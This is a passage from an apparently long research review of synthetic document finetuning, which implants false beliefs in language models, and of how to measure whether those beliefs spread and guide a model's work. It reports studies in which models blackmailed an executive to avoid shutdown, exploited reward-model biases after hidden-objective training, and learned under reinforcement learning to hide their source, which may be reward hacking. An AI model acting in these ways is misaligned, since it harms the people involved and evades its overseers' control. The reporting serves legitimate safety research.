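Training on documents alone made the model mention the tag in its answers and state false claims even when the prompt had no tag. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, and paired each with the original model's answer. They also added documents about true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

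They compared this model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one of the 25 test claims. This model used claims it had not been trained on nearly as often as the ordinary models used the claims they had been trained on, both in questions about a claim's consequences and in rough numerical estimates that depend on the claim. The exception was claims about events after the cutoff. In practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the tag much more often, which counts as a failure.

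The prompt-conditioned model also gave up false claims more easily than ordinary SDF models did. In one test, a simulated user twice told the model that it was wrong. The prompt-conditioned model kept to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the same tag.

### More claims help more than more documents

Sutradhar and Roger then varied the number of training claims. On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the rise came with the first 100 claims, and each tenfold increase in claims after that added roughly 0.1.

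These rates appear to include some answers that cite the tag. Elsewhere, Sutradhar and Roger report lower rates for answers that don't cite it, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000.

Each claim came with 100 documents, so the model trained on 10,000 claims also saw a hundred times as much text as the one trained on 100. Some of the gain could come from the additional training. A smaller experiment suggests the number of claims matters more than the amount of text about each. With 40 training claims, the rate of belief without citing the tag went from 0.08 in the original model to 0.21 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. But this result isn't conclusive, because 500 documents on each of 40 claims is only 20,000 documents, compared with a million for the model trained on 10,000 claims.

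All these test claims came from the same bank as the training claims, and the same language model wrote them. To see whether this made the test too easy, Sutradhar and Roger took 50 claims from two public datasets. Half were false statements that people wrote for a fact-checking dataset, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan". The others were altered facts about well-known people and things, such as the claim that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. For simple questions, the table shows belief without citing the tag.

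| Training claims | Unseen claims from the same bank | Claims from public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.54 | about 0.16 |
| 4,000 | about 0.76 | about 0.6 |

The model believed the public claims from outside the bank less often, but its belief in them rose twice as much with the additional training claims. Training on 100 claims may mostly have taught the model to accept claims that resemble those in the bank, while the larger set taught it to accept a wider range. The researchers also made the public claims harder by keeping only those that the original model rejected, and many are implausible statements about famous people or places. The lower rate of belief could therefore reflect the claims' implausibility as well as their unfamiliar source.

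### Recent events become a weak category

In ordinary SDF, claims about events after the knowledge cutoff tend to be the easiest to implant because nothing in the model's original training data contradicts them. In prompt-conditioned SDF, these claims gave weak results on every test. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model's original training didn't cover the event, so the model attributes the claim to the prompt.

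This may be because the model accepts the claim but doesn't treat it as its own knowledge. An answer that follows the claim about the chrono force but mentions "the provided facts" scores zero. The category also mixes plausible claims with implausible ones, such as a new fundamental force, which would be a startling discovery in any year. Egregious claims were the other weak point, mainly when users challenged them.

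How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two other small open models, behaved much like Qwen3-8B. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed unseen claims around 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims. It did so without citing the tag at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following its prompt openly. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that more capable models may be better at noticing when a claim in the tag conflicts with what they know, but a single larger model can't establish a trend.

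### Learning a claim and learning to adopt one

After ordinary SDF, the claim is in the model's weights, so the cake model answers 450°F even when the claim isn't in its prompt. A prompt-conditioned model is trained to treat any claim in the tag as something it has already learned, including claims it was never trained on. Sutradhar and Roger chose a training setting at which belief did not rise when they left the tag out.

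The result with one document per claim fits this account. A model can't learn anything about a new claim from forty documents about other claims, but those documents may be enough for it to learn how to use the tag. A high belief rate on unseen claims therefore shows that the habit extends to new claims. It is much weaker evidence about whether, in ordinary SDF, a model that learned a claim from documents will apply it elsewhere.

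Testing on unseen claims rules out the explanation that the model is reciting its training documents. In one transcript, the tag contains the claim that Tom Hanks has retired from acting to focus on his pottery business in Maine. When asked about Hanks's upcoming films, the model answers that there are none, names the business "Hanks Pottery" and places it in Waldoboro. It had trained on no documents about this claim, so it must have made these details up. An ordinary SDF model may also make up details, so details in its answers can't be attributed to its training documents without checking that they appear there.

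Unseen claims are less useful for ruling out role-play, because a claim in the prompt works much like an instruction to pretend. Counting any mention of the tag as a failure catches a model that openly follows the prompt, but not one that role-plays without mentioning the tag. The judge can also miss a mention. In one transcript that it scored as belief without citing the tag, the model reasons about when Mark Zuckerberg created the programming language Python "as per the given account", though the question had asked for an answer "based on this account".

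### Training against the measure

To stop the model citing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. A language-model judge read each answer and the reasoning behind it. The model got a reward of 1 if it acted as though the claim were true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.

Belief rates rose after this stage. On the claims from public datasets, the rate without citing had been about 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and Llama, and it was now between 0.74 and 1.00 across the three small model families. Presenting a claim in the tag as a news article or policy document instead of a single sentence also lowered the rate less than before. For Qwen3-8B, that change had previously cut the rate from 0.77 to about 0.4, but now the rate stayed at 0.69 or above.

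Sutradhar and Roger warn that these gains are hard to interpret, because the reward is almost the same as their main measure of belief. The model could raise its score by learning not to mention the tag, without believing the claim any more than before. Their tests used different kinds of questions from those in training, so the results show that the behaviour carries over to new questions but not what causes it.

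In one failed attempt, an early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions, 78% to 93% of the answers that followed the claim also cited the prompt. In another, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

Results were mixed on tests that were less similar to what the reward scored. After reinforcement learning, the model kept to the implanted claim through two rebuttals in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. But when users assumed the true fact in their question, so that the model had to contradict them, it did slightly worse than before. Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activations, which the reward did not score directly.

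They do not claim that the model believes statements about its own situation. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B, after both stages of training, ran a fictional company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 13 of 120 runs with no claim in the tag, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the scenario was a real deployment, which is not a clear difference. The model rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the claim could do little to reduce suspicion.

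## Whether related beliefs change too

Someone who learns that professional bakers use 450°F ovens should also revise their beliefs about related things, such as how long the ovens last or what a bakery's safety rules need to cover. Before SDF was widely used, researchers tested whether models make such revisions, mostly in models whose weights they had edited directly to change a single fact.

### Ripple effects

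Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit teaches a model that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits with questions about such related facts. The editing methods they tested did not consistently change the related facts, and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. Sutradhar and Roger later took some of their test claims from this benchmark, including the claim that Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet.

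The question about Lily-Rose is easy to score because it has one right answer. But a belief makes many of its consequences only more likely, not certain. For example, a hotter oven makes a higher repair bill more likely but doesn't determine the amount. Studies of SDF have mostly tested consequences of this kind.

### Bakery safety rules and repair budgets

Slocum and colleagues use two tests of indirect consequences. Causal Implications questions, such as the one about bakery safety protocols, are about something the claim would affect but don't mention the claim. Fermi Estimates questions, such as the one about maintenance budgets, require a rough calculation of a quantity that would be different if the claim were true. To apply the 450°F claim to the budget estimate, the model has to infer that hotter ovens wear out sooner and that the bakery will therefore repair or replace them more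 often.

For each of the 24 claims, the comparison included the original Llama 3.3 70B and three altered versions. One had a system prompt arguing for the claim, the most effective of 20 written by Claude. Another had its weights edited with AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, and the third was the SDF model. The prompted and SDF models applied the claims to indirectly related topics, but the edited models mostly did not.

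AlphaEdit failed partly because it needs short statements that link one thing to another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each universe context into such statements. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the place and date fixes this, but the edit may then attach to those extra words rather than to the amendment. The edited models often learned one aspect of a claim without connecting it to the others, and more rewordings of each statement didn't reliably help.

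The results also depend on the plausibility category. As with MCQ Distinguish, even the original model often favoured the false version of events dated after the knowledge cutoff, so high scores in this category are weak evidence that an implanted belief has spread to related ones. Egregious claims were harder to implant but could still affect distant topics. For example, the model trained on inverse cube gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

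These tests measure only whether a model works out what would follow if a claim were true. The prompted models did well on them, which confirms that the tests can't distinguish belief from role-play.

### What the judge counts as belief

Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answers. For both tests, it received the question, the model's answer, and the true and false universe contexts, with a note identifying the false one. But the two tests had different instructions for judging vague answers, as the table shows for an answer about bakeries.

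| The answer | Causal Implications | Fermi Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Treats 450°F as standard for cakes | Fits the implanted claim | Fits the implanted claim |
| Treats 350°F as standard for cakes | Fits the reference claim | Fits the reference claim |
| Mentions no detail that separates the two | Fits the reference claim | Ambiguous, so left out |

This difference can change the belief rate a lot. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 24 mention 450°F, 6 mention 350°F and 70 mention no temperature or other telling detail. The belief rate would be 24% under the rule for Causal Implications and 80% under the one for Fermi Estimates. The two rates are therefore not comparable, and a higher rate on Fermi Estimates wouldn't mean the claim had spread further.

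The rule for Fermi Estimates is also strict, counting an answer as belief only if it contains a specific detail from the false account. An answer that budgets more for repairs because bakery ovens "run very hot" gets no credit, while one that mentions the 450°F standard and then gives an ordinary budget could get full credit. Slocum and colleagues say the score covers both the estimate and the reasoning, but the judge's instructions don't include an expected figure or range. The test is therefore better at detecting whether the claim comes up in the reasoning than whether it changes the estimate.

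Three of their transcripts show that one of these can occur without the other. The implanted claim is that traders are drawn to Fibonacci ratios. The question is about the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology and quantitative finance.

| Model | Uses the theory? | Programmes | Students in each | Yearly tuition | Final estimate |
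|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | Yes | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| Prompted | Yes | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| Edited | No | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The SDF model's estimate, which includes $12.7 million of non-tuition income from research partnerships, is nearly three times the other two. This could be because the model believes the theory has created demand for such programmes. But the prompted model's answer cites the same theory and gives almost the same figure as the edited model's answer, which doesn't use it. One answer from each model is too little to tell whether the theory made any difference. Researchers would need to ask each model the same question many times and compare the spread of estimates with the original model's.

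Sutradhar and Roger reused both tests with questions closer to the claim. For the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one Causal Implications question is which national capital in North America is the highest, and one Fermi question is roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. For the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, one question is how old Apple is. Much like the questions in RippleEdits, these take one or two steps to answer, and some have a single right answer. Their judge wasn't told which account was false, and they calculated belief rates over all the questions, so vague answers lowered the rate. Their results are therefore easier to interpret, but they show only that implanting a claim also changes beliefs about its nearest consequences.

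### Probe readings in two smaller models

Spread looks much less reliable in the truth-probe study of two small Llama 3 models, which covered the claims about bad baking advice, a new dwarf planet and arithmetic that depends on location. For each claim, a language model wrote 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely without making them certain. In symbols, a related statement B and an implanted claim R should satisfy

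P(B) < P(B | R) < 1

where P(B | R) is the probability of B if R is true. One statement related to the dwarf planet was that school curricula in the natural sciences had been updated in 2025. The researcher checked the statements by hand and removed any that merely restated the claim. The study also used the negation of each related statement, which should become less likely, and 20 unrelated statements as controls, such as that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

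The probe compares the model's average activations on true statements with its average activations on false ones. It gives each new statement a score between 0 and 1 according to whether its activations fall on the true or the false side. The table shows how much the average score changed with training.

| Claim | Model size (parameters) | Change in the claim | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
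|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad baking advice | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Bad baking advice | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The two models differed most clearly on the baking advice. In the smaller model, belief in related statements rose about half as much as belief in the claim itself. In the larger model, belief in the claim rose by 0.38, but belief in related statements hardly changed. Only the arithmetic claim had the expected effect in both models, raising belief in related statements and lowering belief in their negations.

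The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the smaller model already gave it a score of 0.94, so the model had little new to learn. The scores also don't behave quite like probabilities, which should add up to 1 for a statement and its negation. Before training, the smaller model's averages for the dwarf planet were 0.82 for the related statements and 0.38 for their negations, a total of 1.20. Small changes such as −0.02 or +0.05 are therefore not clear evidence that a belief changed.

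### Which statements moved most

In the probe study, a model's firmest opinions tended to change the most. Statements with very low scores before training tended to have the largest rises, and those with very high scores the largest falls. The rank correlation between the starting score and the change averaged −0.67 for related statements and −0.39 for negations, where −1 would mean that a higher starting score always went with a larger fall or smaller rise.

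Part of this could be regression to the mean, in which a score that is extreme partly by chance is usually followed by a less extreme one. But the unrelated statements should then show the same pattern, and they showed no systematic trend. The scale may also make small changes near the ends look large, because one of the study's plots uses log-odds, on which a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The training also brought plainly true and plainly false statements closer together on the probe, which would pull extreme scores towards the middle.

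An average change near zero can hide changes in both directions. In the larger model, the statements related to baking started at 0.47 on average. If the unlikely ones rose and the likely ones fell, they could cancel out and give an average change of about −0.02. The claim should make all 20 statements more likely, so this wouldn't count as the belief spreading, but the related beliefs would still have changed.

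### Changes to unrelated beliefs

The unrelated statements test whether training changes beliefs that have nothing to do with the claim. The larger model's scores for these statements mostly stayed the same, but some of the smaller model's scores changed. Some of the apparent spread to related beliefs in the smaller model may therefore come from training disturbing its beliefs in general, rather than from what the claim implies.

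Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF on a single claim made models more likely to judge invented things real, a side effect that such controls could miss. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of "real" relative to "fictional" as the next word. For inventions that the model had never seen, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, the average probability of "real" was 0.008 in the original Qwen3-8B and 0.343 across 25 models after SDF. The probability for famous fictions such as Hogwarts rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, and the models remained just as confident about real things.

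A likely explanation is that the documents describe made-up people, institutes and discoveries with complete confidence, so the model learns that an unfamiliar name probably belongs to something real. This could be mistaken for an implanted belief spreading to related ones, even though it has nothing to do with cakes or gravity. For example, a model that has become more willing to accept unfamiliar things might accept a new bakery safety standard whether or not it connects the standard with 450°F. Good controls would therefore include invented but plausible statements on other subjects, as well as established facts about animals.

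### Why the results differ

The studies used models of different sizes, with 70 billion parameters in Slocum and colleagues' case, but size alone doesn't explain the results well. Within the probe study, the smaller model showed more spread, and some of Sutradhar and Roger's models with 7 or 8 billion parameters applied claims to their nearest consequences. Slocum and colleagues also tested models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed level or rose with size, but those tests measured belief in the claims themselves or compared the two universe contexts, so they don't show how size affects spread.

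How belief is measured probably matters more. When a model writes an answer about a bakery's budget, it can recall the claim and reason about oven wear. A probe reads the model's activations on a finished statement, so the model has no chance to reason first. People also hold many beliefs whose consequences they would work out only if asked. The 8-billion-parameter model might therefore get a low probe score on a statement about oven repairs but still reach the right conclusion in a written answer. Asking it about the same 20 statements, with and without time to reason, would test this explanation.

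Some claims are also more strongly linked to their consequences than others. Schools update their science curricula for many reasons, so one more dwarf planet should barely change the probability that they did so in 2025, and a model that left its estimate unchanged would be making only a small mistake. By contrast, if arithmetic varied from place to place, much of engineering, trade and science would have to work differently, which may be why that claim affected related statements in both models. As Hase and colleagues argued about model editing in general, nobody knows exactly how far such beliefs should move. The probe study specifies whether belief in each statement should rise or fall, but not by how much, so it can't distinguish a weak link from a model's failure to draw the conclusion.

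It may also matter whether the documents introduce something new or contradict something the model already believes. Jose and Stastny found that SDF affected what models learned from later training in predictable ways when it added new associations, but not when it had to override existing ones. Whether an implanted belief spreads to related topics could depend on the same difference. The research behind the Fibonacci theory was invented for the documents, while the baking advice contradicts what the model has read about cakes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the dwarf planet was also new, and the larger model's belief in statements related to it fell slightly.

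### Do the documents already contain the answers?

Universe contexts spell out the consequences of the claim being implanted, so a question that sounds indirect may only test recall. For example, the context for the claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 also describes a six-week ban that followed, the reaction of campaign groups and the plans of legislatures in other states.

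The universe context for the Fibonacci claim says that high-frequency trading firms use the theory in their algorithms, and one of the practical tasks is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. The Causal Implications question about which courses a finance degree should require is further removed, because the context doesn't mention degrees. But the context does attribute the effect to the brain's response to price charts, which makes neuroscience an easy course to recommend. The pipeline also turns the context into 40,000 documents of many types, and if one type is a course syllabus, some documents may discuss exactly what finance students should learn.

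The wording of a question can also give hints. The question about tuition revenue asks what has driven the creation of new programmes "since 2018", the year of the fictional Dr Marconi's discovery. Because the question already combines psychology, finance and the right year, the model doesn't have to produce the theory entirely unprompted.

Slocum and colleagues don't describe how they wrote the indirect questions or report checking them for overlap with the documents. In the probe study, the researcher removed restatements of the claim but did not report searching the documents for the related statements. In both studies, some of the apparent spread to related beliefs could therefore be recall of the documents.

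Overlap between the training documents and the test questions also complicates one of Slocum and colleagues' main explanations for why implanted beliefs spread to related topics. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But more varied documents also cover more topics, so they are more likely to cover the topics in the test.

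Sutradhar and Roger checked that no test claim appeared among the training claims or was too similar in meaning to one. Their prompt-conditioned model therefore could not have memorised the consequences of the test claims, yet it nearly matched ordinary SDF models on both tests for most categories. So a model of this size can work out at least the more direct consequences of a claim for itself when the claim is in its prompt. An ordinary SDF model has to recall the claim first. It had also trained on 10,000 documents about the claim, and Sutradhar and Roger don't report comparing those documents with the test questions.

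### How to rule out overlap

In a better experiment, people who know about baking could list 40 changes that would follow from baking cakes at 450°F, and the direction of each, before anyone writes a universe context. For example, ovens would wear out sooner, burns would be worse and cakes would need less time. The researchers would then randomly split the list in half and write two universe contexts, each including only its own half. They would generate a set of documents from each context and train a separate model on each set.

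The writing model may include a consequence even if the context omits it, so the researchers would also need to search each set of documents for its omitted consequences. A keyword search for "repair", "maintenance" and "service life" would find many mentions of oven wear, and a language model could look for less obvious ones. The researchers would then delete every document that touches on an omitted consequence, report how many they deleted, and keep the two sets the same size. The people writing the test questions should see only the list of consequences, so that no telltale dates or names from the contexts or documents get into the questions.

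Each question would then concern a consequence stated for one model and omitted for the other, so differences in question difficulty would not skew the comparison. If the models did about as well on omitted consequences as on stated ones, they would be working the consequences out. If their answers on omitted consequences were no different from the original model's, the questions on stated ones would mostly be testing memory. The result would most likely fall somewhere in between, and the gap between stated and omitted consequences would show how much previous scores depended on overlap between the documents and the questions.

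Two more comparisons would help interpret the result. Training on thousands of documents about bakeries may change how a model writes about ovens, whatever temperature the documents give. Training a third model on similar documents that give 350°F would show how large that effect is. For numerical estimates, the researchers could also ask the original model to assume that cakes bake at 450°F and measure how much its repair budget changes over a hundred answers. This would give the same model's estimate of how much difference the claim should make, though not the correct answer.

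## Whether the model uses the claim in its work

Users who ask about repair budgets or safety rules are still asking the model for information about baking. Users also give models jobs, such as writing a program or handling a company's email, without mentioning the claim. The claim can affect the result only if the model recalls it during the job and acts on it. Some trained models do this. Others state the implanted claim when asked about it but work as if they had never learned it.

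### Smart ovens and trading algorithms

The best evidence that models use implanted claims in their work comes from Slocum and colleagues' Downstream Tasks test. Each task describes a job, lists the software tools available and sets realistic requirements. For the cake claim, the jobs include writing code for a smart oven and making a web page with an example recipe.

As on the other tests, belief rates were high except for egregious claims. Prompted models showed the same pattern, while edited models mostly failed to use the claims. Even the original model often favoured the false version of events that came after its knowledge cutoff, so the most convincing results are for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff.

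The job descriptions look nothing like the news articles and textbook passages in the training data, which makes the result more impressive, but they can contain strong hints. For the claim that traders are unconsciously drawn to Fibonacci ratios, one task is to improve a trading algorithm that predicts price movements badly. The model is told that human traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, offered a toolkit for modelling their behaviour, and asked which factors in trader psychology matter. With these hints, a model that has learned the theory hardly needs to think of it unprompted.

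The SDF model's answer cites the fictional Dr Marconi's research and sets the price levels in its code to 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618, which are Fibonacci ratios. It also adds three unexplained "neural activation coefficients". The edited model's plan includes the same three levels, yet Slocum and colleagues label it as not using the claim. That label is reasonable, because real traders have long used Fibonacci levels as a rule of thumb, so a model can know about them without believing the theory. But the two models then differ more in the research they cite than in what their software would do. The smart oven is a better test, because a default of 450°F would burn cakes.

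In these transcripts, the models only write a plan or code. They run no tools, so they get no results that might change their answers. A model working on a real trading system would get results showing whether the Fibonacci levels predicted anything.

### Jobs done without the claim

The judge's instructions for Downstream Tasks are stricter than those for the indirect questions. An answer counts as belief only if it contains specific, accurate details that the model couldn't have inferred from the task description. Going along with the prompt's assumptions or discussing the topic in general terms doesn't count. This should stop the hints in the trading task from producing false positives on their own.

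When in doubt, the judge has to label the answer ambiguous, which removes it from the score. This will often happen when a model does the job competently without touching on the claim, for example by writing a smart-oven program that lets the user choose the temperature. So a high rate shows that the model usually relied on the implanted claim when its answer revealed which version it was using, but not how often the claim came up.

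How much this matters depends on the claim. A web page with a cake recipe has to give a temperature, so a model that doesn't use the implanted claim will probably write 350°F and lower the score. But a model that doesn't use the Fibonacci theory will usually not mention it, and its answer may be left out of the score.

Sutradhar and Roger avoid this problem by calculating the rate over all answers. Their tasks include debugging code where the correct fix depends on the claim, so a model that ignores the claim fails. On these tasks, their ordinary SDF models did better than their prompt-conditioned model, even after that model was trained with reinforcement learning. The models were versions of Qwen3-8B, so a small model can also use an implanted claim in its work. But a bug that the model can fix only by using the claim is a strong reminder of it.

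### Documents that changed opinions but not tasks

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a much less favourable result. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of medical conditions. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions about these subjects, but didn't change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

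The same researchers also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect was strongest on direct political questions and weaker on questions about broader worldview, but it also appeared in a downstream task that tested for gender bias. They conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than implanting beliefs as facts does.

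That conclusion may be right, but the format and the subject changed together. The choice of task may also matter, because a task that tests for gender bias suits political training better than it suits training on medical overdiagnosis.

It's also unclear how a model's work should change after it learns about factory farming. Someone who reads that chickens suffer more than they had thought may feel worse about the industry but still give a friend the same recipe for roast chicken. A model that did the same would be counted as failing to transfer the belief, although it might believe everything in the documents. The cake claim doesn't have this problem, because anyone who believes it and wants a good cake will set the oven to 450°F. A task such as drafting a screening policy would be a fairer test of the documents on medical overdiagnosis, because the facts should affect the advice.

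The difference may arise because conversations train the model in the same role it later plays when doing the task. They contain an assistant's replies, so the model learns to be an assistant with certain views. An article about the gig economy gives the model information about the world but doesn't show what an assistant should do about it.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) offers some support for this by testing the reverse effect, of tasks on opinions. The researchers finetuned models on professional content about portfolio allocation, revenue forecasting and pricing, in which any political slant was incidental. The models' political views on other subjects shifted roughly 75% as much as those of models trained on deliberately slanted economics material. So training a model to do a job in a certain way can change its opinions on unrelated matters. But the experiment had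 no SDF models for comparison, so it doesn't show that documents would have had less effect.

To separate the effect of format from that of content, an experiment would have to put the same facts about factory farming into both articles and conversations, train a model on each, and give both models the same tasks. When Slocum and colleagues compared the two formats for factual claims such as the one about cakes, conversations had no clear advantage. This suggests the difference between facts and opinions may matter more than the format.

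### Knowing a claim but not thinking of it

Apollo Research worked mainly with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It attributes its models' failure to use what they had learned to a lack of salience, meaning that nothing in the task prompts them to use the claim.

A simple way to express this is to split the chance that a model uses a claim into two parts:

P(uses the claim) = P(recalls it during the task) × P(acts on it, once recalled)

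A direct question about oven temperature makes the model almost certain to recall the claim, so it measures little about whether the model would recall it during a task. Suppose a model recalls the claim in 20% of tasks and acts on it in 90% of those. It will use the claim in only 18% of tasks, even though it might answer every direct question in line with the claim. Another model might recall the claim in every task but act on it in only 18%, perhaps because it doubts the claim. The two models would get the same score for different reasons. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, researchers can partly tell these cases apart by checking whether the claim appears in that reasoning.

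Salience can also be too high, so that a model brings up the implanted subject when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that an advisory committee unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one example, a user asks what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the model mentions Relyvrio. Even with the document tag and web pages, their models mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

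Apollo tried four changes to make its models use what they had learned. Each change also makes success on a task weaker evidence that the claim generalises far.

| Change | Why it should help | Why success then shows less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the document tag | The model no longer learns to bring up the claim mainly after the tag | The model may bring up the claim whether or not it is relevant |
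| Leave out the web pages | The training data is entirely about the implanted subject | The model may bring up the claim whether or not it is relevant |
| Write documents closer to the test task | Words in the task remind the model of the documents | The documents may state what to do in the task |
| Put the test prompt in front of the documents | The model learns to associate that prompt with the claim | The model has already seen the test prompt |

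Apollo gives an example of bringing the documents closer to the task. If the documents say that European regulators prefer defensive programming, meaning code that guards against errors, the model may not apply this when asked to reorganise the code of a TypeScript web service. The researchers could instead write documents saying that EU rules require try-catch blocks, a standard way of handling errors, in reorganised TypeScript services.

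With the first set of documents, the model has to recall a general preference, recognise that it applies to this code and work out how to satisfy it, whereas with the second it only has to recall an instruction for this kind of job. Apollo saw large improvements from changes like this in some experiments, and suggests that the problem may mostly affect smaller models.

Putting the test prompts in front of the documents gave the best recall. But it made some models write in the style of their training documents and left them worse at holding a conversation, so Apollo largely stopped doing it.

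These changes are acceptable for Apollo's purposes, but they matter when someone cites the resulting behaviour as evidence that implanted beliefs generalise to new tasks by themselves.

A control task could show whether a model uses a claim because it is relevant. For example, researchers could ask the cake model to write software for a pottery kiln, a greenhouse heater and a cake oven. A model that applies the claim sensibly would use 450°F only for the cake oven. If the model also used 450°F for the greenhouse heater, the cake oven result would be weak evidence that it uses the claim because it is relevant.

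This doesn't explain why Slocum and colleagues' models used their claims in tasks even with the tag and web pages. The hints are probably part of the reason. Their trading task brings up trader psychology, whereas a programming job may contain nothing related to regulators. The scoring is probably another part, because leaving out ambiguous answers can hide cases where a model never recalled the claim. The two groups also used different models and claims. Their results are compatible if models generally act on an implanted claim once they recall it, but often need a cue to recall it.

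### Documents about the model itself

Some researchers use synthetic documents to tell a model about its own character and principles, hoping it will behave accordingly. Unlike the cake claim, a claim such as "the model never deceives users" becomes true if the model learns it and acts on it. The model may also have less existing knowledge to override than it has about cakes.

In a 2025 study of hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues trained a language model on synthetic documents describing biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that the documents described but this further training had not covered.

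However, the documents may have taught the model only which answers reward models score highly, while the later demonstrations taught it to seek high scores. The result therefore shows that documents can extend a behaviour the model has already begun to learn, but it is weaker evidence that documents alone would produce it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect of documents alone in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. These models and the comparison models then had the same general training in conversation, which did not aim to teach any particular behaviour.

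In one test, much like Sutradhar and Roger's email scenario, the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't cover this situation, and the researchers didn't write the stories with it in mind. This is the clearest case so far of documents changing a model's actions in a setting very different from what they describe.

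This took a lot of text, though. One collection of more than 300 million tokens, about 15 times as much as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Smaller collections also helped, and 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour on this kind of test.

Training on conversations had a larger effect with less text. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about zero on a set of three tests, including one for blackmail. The comparison is rough because the starting models and tests differed.

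### Acting on a principle or copying a character

The models may have blackmailed less without applying the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and then behave as AIs usually do in fiction. Stories about well-behaved AIs would change how it expects an AI character to act. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test involving sabotage of cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

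They also checked whether models with better knowledge of the constitution behaved better. Across their experimental models, factual recall of the constitution correlated closely with scores on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. They take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the principles rather than just memorised the text. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. Later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended scores.

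Even a model that knows the principles may not fully treat them as its own. Kutasov and colleagues got different results when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The cake claim doesn't raise this problem, because the model can apply it without deciding whether the claim is about itself.

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found a clearer gap between knowledge and behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained it on Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with a list of positive traits. To test recall, they asked abstract questions, such as one asking for three important values, and scored how well the answers matched the list. Training on documents improved recall much more than training on example conversations. But the first models trained on documents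 didn't reliably show the traits in conversation.

Later versions did better. The team used four tests of behaviour, all different from the training data:

- whether the model, acting as a therapist, would confirm a client's delusions
- whether it would break rules when under pressure to meet a target
- whether it would do things such as leak information when its goals or autonomy were under threat
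- whether an AI auditor could get it to violate one of its traits over five turns of conversation

Documents improved the results on most of these tests, and example conversations improved them on all four. Using both often worked better than using either alone.

The team spent many weeks on documents that didn't work before it got these results. Among other changes, it added explanations to the documents of why Gemini acted as it did, and it used results from the auditor test to guide its revisions. The result therefore shows that documents can change behaviour when researchers keep revising them for that purpose, but a first attempt may well change only what the model says about itself.

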